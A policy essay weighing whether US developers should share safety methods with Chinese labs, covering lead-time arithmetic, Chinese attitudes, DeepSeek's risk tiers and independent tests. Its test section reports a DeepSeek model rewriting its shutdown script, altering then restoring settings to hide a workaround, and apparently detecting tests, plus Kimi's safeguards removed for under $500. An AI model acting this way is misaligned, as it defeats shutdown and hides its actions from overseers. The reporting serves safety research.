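A small calculation with invented numbers can show how much accident risk sharing has to remove to make up for a shorter lead. In this example, an American developer is 26 weeks ahead of a foreign lab and is considering sending it a method for reducing cheating. Without the method, the foreign lab has a 4 percent chance of a severe accident in the coming year. Using the method would remove a quarter of that risk. There is a 50 percent chance that the lab would use the method if it were sent and would not have had it otherwise. Sending it therefore reduces the expected risk by 4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.5 percentage points.

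The method also saves the foreign lab three weeks of experiments, so the lead falls to 23 weeks. To compare this loss with the accident risk that sharing removes, the developer must estimate how much each lost week raises the chance of an equally severe harm, such as a rushed release at home or a hostile use of the stronger foreign model. If each lost week adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, three weeks add 0.3 points. Sharing is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.3 points of accident risk, and here it removes 0.5.

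The next table shows the net benefit of sharing, in percentage points, when one assumption changes at a time. A negative number means the developer should keep the method to itself.

| Assumption | Low value | Net benefit | High value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign lab's accident risk | 2% | −0.05 | 8% | +0.7 |
| Share of that risk the method removes | 10% | −0.1 | 50% | +0.7 |
| Chance that sharing leads to use | 20% | −0.1 | 80% | +0.5 |
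| Weeks of lead lost | 1 | +0.4 | 6 | −0.1 |
| Price of a lost week, in points | 0.01 | +0.47 | 1 | −2.5 |

Any of the five factors can reverse the answer, but the value of a week of lead changes it most, partly because there is so little evidence to narrow the range of estimates. People who want a larger lead over China rarely say how large it should be, let alone what one week of it is worth. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* describes publishing alignment methods as giving up one second of lead to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes. Sharing always wins at that ratio, but the ratio is an assumption of the proposal.

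The assumptions are also not independent. A training recipe that improves the product is likely to be used and to shorten the lead by several weeks. A safeguard that slows development could even lengthen the lead if the foreign lab adopted it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a forum post, raises the opposite concern, that careful labs will adopt such safeguards and fall behind while reckless ones ignore them.

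A week of lead also allows a longer pause against some rivals than others. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas and technology that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, or only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. So each week of lead allows, on average, about two weeks of pause against a follower with less computing power, but less than one week against a follower with the same amount.

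*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers one way to estimate how much a week of delay reduces the chance of catastrophe. It models three competing labs in a deliberately grim scenario in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. One more month of delay lowers the *cumulative hazard*, the risk added up over the whole period, by 0.083. Three weeks would lower it by about 0.057 and reduce the chance of catastrophe to roughly 73.5 percent. That is about half a percentage point per week, five times the figure in the example, and at that rate sharing would do more harm than good.

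But in a world that dangerous, the foreign lab's accident risk would also be higher than 4 percent. If the lab were as hazardous as each of Gan's three, its cumulative hazard would be about 0.46. The method removes a quarter of the hazard and has an even chance of being used, so sharing it would lower the hazard by about 0.058 on average. The benefit and harm of sharing would then be almost equal. The near tie is a coincidence. But people who think a lost week is very dangerous usually also think AI accidents are very likely, and only the first belief counts against sharing.

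Gan's estimate also applies only if the leading labs would use the extra weeks to slow down. In the model they don't, and competing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. If there were only a one in ten chance that American labs would use three extra weeks for caution, the estimated harm from losing lead time would fall to about 0.05 points a week, and sharing would be better even with the foreign lab's risk at 4 percent. Somebody who mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with a stronger model could still estimate a high harm for each lost week, since that fear doesn't depend on how American labs use their lead.

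Capability leakage could even make everyone safer. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead by hurrying. Gan accepts that real publication falls well short of this, since papers come out late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Sharing one safety method would not remove a lab's reason to race.

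## Whether foreign labs would accept and use the findings

In the break-even example, whether sharing was worthwhile depended partly on how likely the foreign lab was to use the method. The real chance probably varies a lot between findings, but Chinese officials' and developers' responses to American safety work give some idea of what raises or lowers it. China is the main case because most of the strongest developers outside the United States are Chinese.

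### What Chinese officials and developers object to

In his September essay calling for AI companies to slow down, Amodei also asked the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese officials and state media read the essay mainly as an attack on their country. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society, thinks the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States withholds computing power.

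This suspicion predates the essay. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to four attendees, the Chinese delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Chinese companies have become wary too. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology firms declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress in July 2026, while Washington was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models.

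Some people close to the Chinese government are open to talks. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that China and the United States should build a dialogue on AI because they increasingly need to cooperate (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents later that month.

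Unlike the proposals that Chinese officials call containment, the hypothetical developer's remedy for cheating would not limit what China can build or buy, and a Chinese lab could test it before relying on it. Fear of containment therefore gives a lab little reason to ignore a published method, although it might well lead the lab to refuse a private offer that came with conditions or through the US government.

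Chinese developers complain instead that American companies want to keep the best AI for themselves. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post that the most advanced AI "should be supplied to everyone, in an open and cheap way". Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do this, and compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. DeepSeek did not endorse the post, but *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) found that comments from Chinese technologists overwhelmingly supported it. Zhang argues that many of these technologists used to think they shared their American counterparts' aims, but have begun to see the Americans as motivated by hostility to China.

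### Which risks Chinese leaders take seriously

Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, thinks American safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that Chinese policymakers are more concerned about political and social risks. They do not want AI to produce deepfakes of leaders, give the "wrong" answers about Taiwan, make users psychologically dependent or set off unrest, and most of their rules target these problems. Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself, but they have less computing power and believe the point at which it might escape human control is far off.

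Chan sees limited signs that two larger dangers are getting more attention, namely hacking, especially since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and AI that operates beyond human control. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in July, and a senior official at China's internet regulator later warned of it in stronger terms, citing the American models that had broken out of their tests. Chinese state media had widely covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure of that attack therefore seems to have affected thinking in Beijing as well as at Anthropic, although OpenAI did not send it specifically to anyone in China.

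Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, argues on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously and is planning a lot of regulation, but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Chan and Schaefer differ mostly in emphasis. Both accounts imply that Chinese officials would probably be interested in a method for stopping agents from breaking into other people's systems, but would receive it badly as part of an argument that China should slow down.

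Official views of loss of control have also changed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. In September 2026, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, a national standards committee published the third version of its AI safety framework, which warns that the most powerful models may get around safeguards and resist shutdown.

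### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing a model

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model's abilities with those of existing models and puts the new model in one of three tiers, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains.

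| Tier | The model's ability in the area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A passed safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a written record of a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines |

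DeepSeek requires a separate approval before anyone can download a model it has approved for its own online service, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company tests every model it plans to release openly with the online service's safeguards removed, because those safeguards do not come with the weights. It also distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so, Liu Xiaojie reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026).

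Because the tiers compare a model with its competitors, the standard can loosen as competitors release more dangerous models. Suppose a DeepSeek model needs the committee's approval today because it matches the best open model at finding software flaws. If Alibaba releases a stronger open model next month, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, though it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could reply that attackers would use Alibaba's model anyway, but if every lab reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The committee is also internal, with at least seven members from teams such as management, security and law, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks it needs them.

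The policy is still a real change from July, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company would release even its strongest models openly and that he saw no advantage in keeping them closed, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026). DeepSeek continues to defend open release because it says this helps research, innovation and society's defences, but it has now said in writing that it may hold a model back.

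### What tests of Chinese models have found

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. In one, the model solved a series of mathematics problems on a simulated computer. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania* reports that a message warned the model that going on to the next problem would start a script that shut it down. The model could accept the shutdown or rewrite the script.

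The model disabled the script in 39 percent of trials when it received only the warning, and in 2.56 percent when the testers also explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun's researchers think the model's drive to finish the job can override caution, but they do not conclude that it consciously wanted to survive. In other tests, it changed the computer's settings to get around a restriction and then changed them back, so that someone checking afterwards might have noticed nothing.

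The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* adds that the model did better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 systems on several tests, including one involving blackmail. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used the same public interface as any customer. It warned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

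Concordia AI, the Beijing safety group that visited OpenAI, reported a similar problem in late November. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent of the time with them. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those safeguards.

The fullest comparison with American models concerns Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model that newer versions have since replaced. Researchers from several universities, the Anthropic Fellows Program and other organisations compared it with DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and Clark summarises their results in *Import AI 454*. Kimi's dual-use abilities were similar to those of the two American models, but it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. In an automated audit, it also scored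 substantially higher than both American models on misaligned behaviour, flattery and cooperation with misuse.

An expert then spent about 10 hours and less than $500 of computing power on removing Kimi's safeguards. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 100 percent to 5 percent, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but he also says the research is proof that Moonshot made a very good model and notes that its safety problems were less severe than DeepSeek's.

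British and American officials got similar results when they tested a later model, Kimi K3, in July, before Moonshot released its weights (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Forkast reports that the safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting to exploit software flaws, and that it helped with offensive operations "without pushback".

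Chinese labs publish few safety results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found a published safety result for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine had one by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Its count includes many older and smaller models and leaves out any testing the companies do in private. DeepSeek, for example, had tested its models for severe risks by September 2025 without announcing it, a source told the South China Morning Post (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, 2025).

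### What Chinese and American researchers tell each other

Concordia AI visited OpenAI in October on a trip that also included meetings with technology companies in New York and Washington and an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, and a colleague, Kwan Yee Ng, said they discussed Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate a slowdown. According to Maxwell, the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

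As far as anyone has reported, the two sides exchanged views and information about each other's intentions, but no unpublished training methods. Such exchanges are still useful because an American developer deciding whether to send a method to a Chinese lab has to guess whether the lab would use it, and people who talk to Chinese developers regularly can guess better.

Scientists have met more formally through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed a statement on red lines. They agreed, for example, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or consistently mislead its designers about how dangerous it is. The statement set goals and left developers to work out how to meet them.

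Other contacts produce joint work, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which Ng contributed. In July, Bengio spoke at a forum in Shanghai alongside Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the policy scholar Xue Lan. They discussed open weights and self-improving AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A Chinese lab could learn from such meetings which problems foreign scientists consider urgent, but it would still need published papers for most of the solutions.

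### Western methods in Chinese labs

DeepSeek's use of Constitutional AI is the clearest case of a Chinese lab adopting a Western safety method, and the method also improved its product. In several less clear cases, the benefit was mainly to safety.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese framework in July 2025, along with test results, that built on global best practice. DeepSeek's new policy refers to red lines from the second version of that framework, and the company says its own red lines draw partly on the emerging international discussion. So the general idea seems to have taken more than three years to get from Anthropic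 to DeepSeek, with help from Chinese institutions.

Tests may spread faster. Fangcun's shutdown experiment closely resembles one that Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published in 2025. In both, models worked through mathematics problems and could rewrite a shutdown script. DeepSeek used both standard industry tests and its own for the safety results in its 2025 paper in Nature. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) calls the paper the first peer-reviewed study of this kind by a major AI company.

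Safety promises spread fastest between labs, but they are the weakest evidence of what labs will do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that seventeen Chinese companies made safety commitments very similar to those that developers from several countries had made in Seoul in 2024. But AI Frontiers (2025) found that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

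Recent practice is more encouraging. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced hacking abilities, according to Actualno. American labs had limited their own models' hacking abilities earlier in the year, but it isn't clear whether the Chinese companies learned from the American labs or responded to the same danger independently.

### Why a lab might not use a finding

A Chinese lab might fail to use a safety method because it doesn't know about it, can't afford it, has no reason to use it or doesn't trust the source. Sharing the method solves the first problem, and including full instructions can help a little with the second.

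Missing knowledge explains less of the weakness in Chinese models' safeguards than one might expect. Chinese researchers were already publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in early 2024, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). In late 2025, researchers at the China Media Project got DeepSeek's R1 and an Alibaba model to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the trick they used on Alibaba's model was one that people had been using on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked. Alibaba could have learned about such an old jailbreak without OpenAI sharing any secrets.

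The Kimi study also suggests that Chinese labs know how to train a model to refuse. Kimi and DeepSeek's model both refused questions about sensitive Chinese politics more often than the American models did. Clark saw no matching test on sensitive Western topics, so the gap may partly reflect cultural knowledge. But Chinese regulators require political refusals, and a lab that can train a model to make those can presumably train it to refuse questions about anthrax.

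Knowledge matters more for faults that appear first in the most capable models, because the leading developer may have published little about them. The hypothetical remedy for cheating would be worth more to a Chinese lab if it addressed a new kind of cheating rather than one already widely documented.

The evidence about cost is less direct. The chip shortage makes safety tests expensive for Chinese labs, so they should be much more willing to adopt a cheap method. In Fangcun's test, one explicit instruction removed more than 90% of the shutdown sabotage without extra training.

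Incentives probably matter most. China's binding rules mainly cover what applications do to their users, and SemiAnalysis found that they do not require developers to assess or publish the risks posed by a model's abilities. Experts quoted by DigiTimes say Chinese firms keep quiet about risks to avoid damaging market confidence, while American firms publish their assessments partly to help raise money.

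Law can change this, as it has in the West. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five American developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. A Chinese rule requiring tests for loss of control would probably do more to get a testing method used than American papers about it would.

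The likelihood of such a rule may depend on the size of the American lead. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) argues that Beijing relaxes its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If that is right, the larger lead that Anthropic wants could make Chinese regulators less demanding. But the tightening has been largely ideological, so a more confident government might add rules on speech rather than safety.

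Distrust does the most harm to private exchanges. A Chinese lab might suspect that an American rival's software contains a backdoor, or that an offer of help is an attempt to learn what the lab is working on. Chinese evaluators can help, because DeepSeek may take a warning from Fangcun or Concordia more seriously than the same warning from Anthropic.

Some findings would be of little use even to a lab that wanted to use them. Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring run on the companies' own servers, so they cannot protect a model that someone has downloaded. For labs that release their weights, the useful findings are about how to change the model itself in ways that are hard to undo. The $500 attack on Kimi shows that much work remains on this problem.

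### What Chinese labs could teach American ones

American researchers already depend on Chinese models for some safety work. In one experiment that Clark describes, Anthropic used Alibaba's Qwen models to study how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Human researchers recovered 23 percent of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, and a team of AI agents recovered 97 percent. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training system, the method brought no statistically significant improvement. A lab that receives a method developed on someone else's model should therefore expect to repeat the tests.

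DeepSeek tests its models without their outer safeguards. This could also be useful to companies that never release weights, since a spy who stole a model would get it without those safeguards. American labs already give some testers such versions, and could require this test before even storing a dangerous model.

Chinese rules offer lessons too. Most new public AI models in China must pass government tests before release. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, the Future of Life Institute gave all the Chinese companies in its December 2025 index a D, but its reviewers thought China's binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents made Chinese firms more accountable than Western ones in some respects.

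Those incident reports go to Chinese authorities, and American labs would learn from them only if the authorities passed them on. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open models. Based on how China handled COVID-19, Schaefer expects that the government would then not share what had happened.
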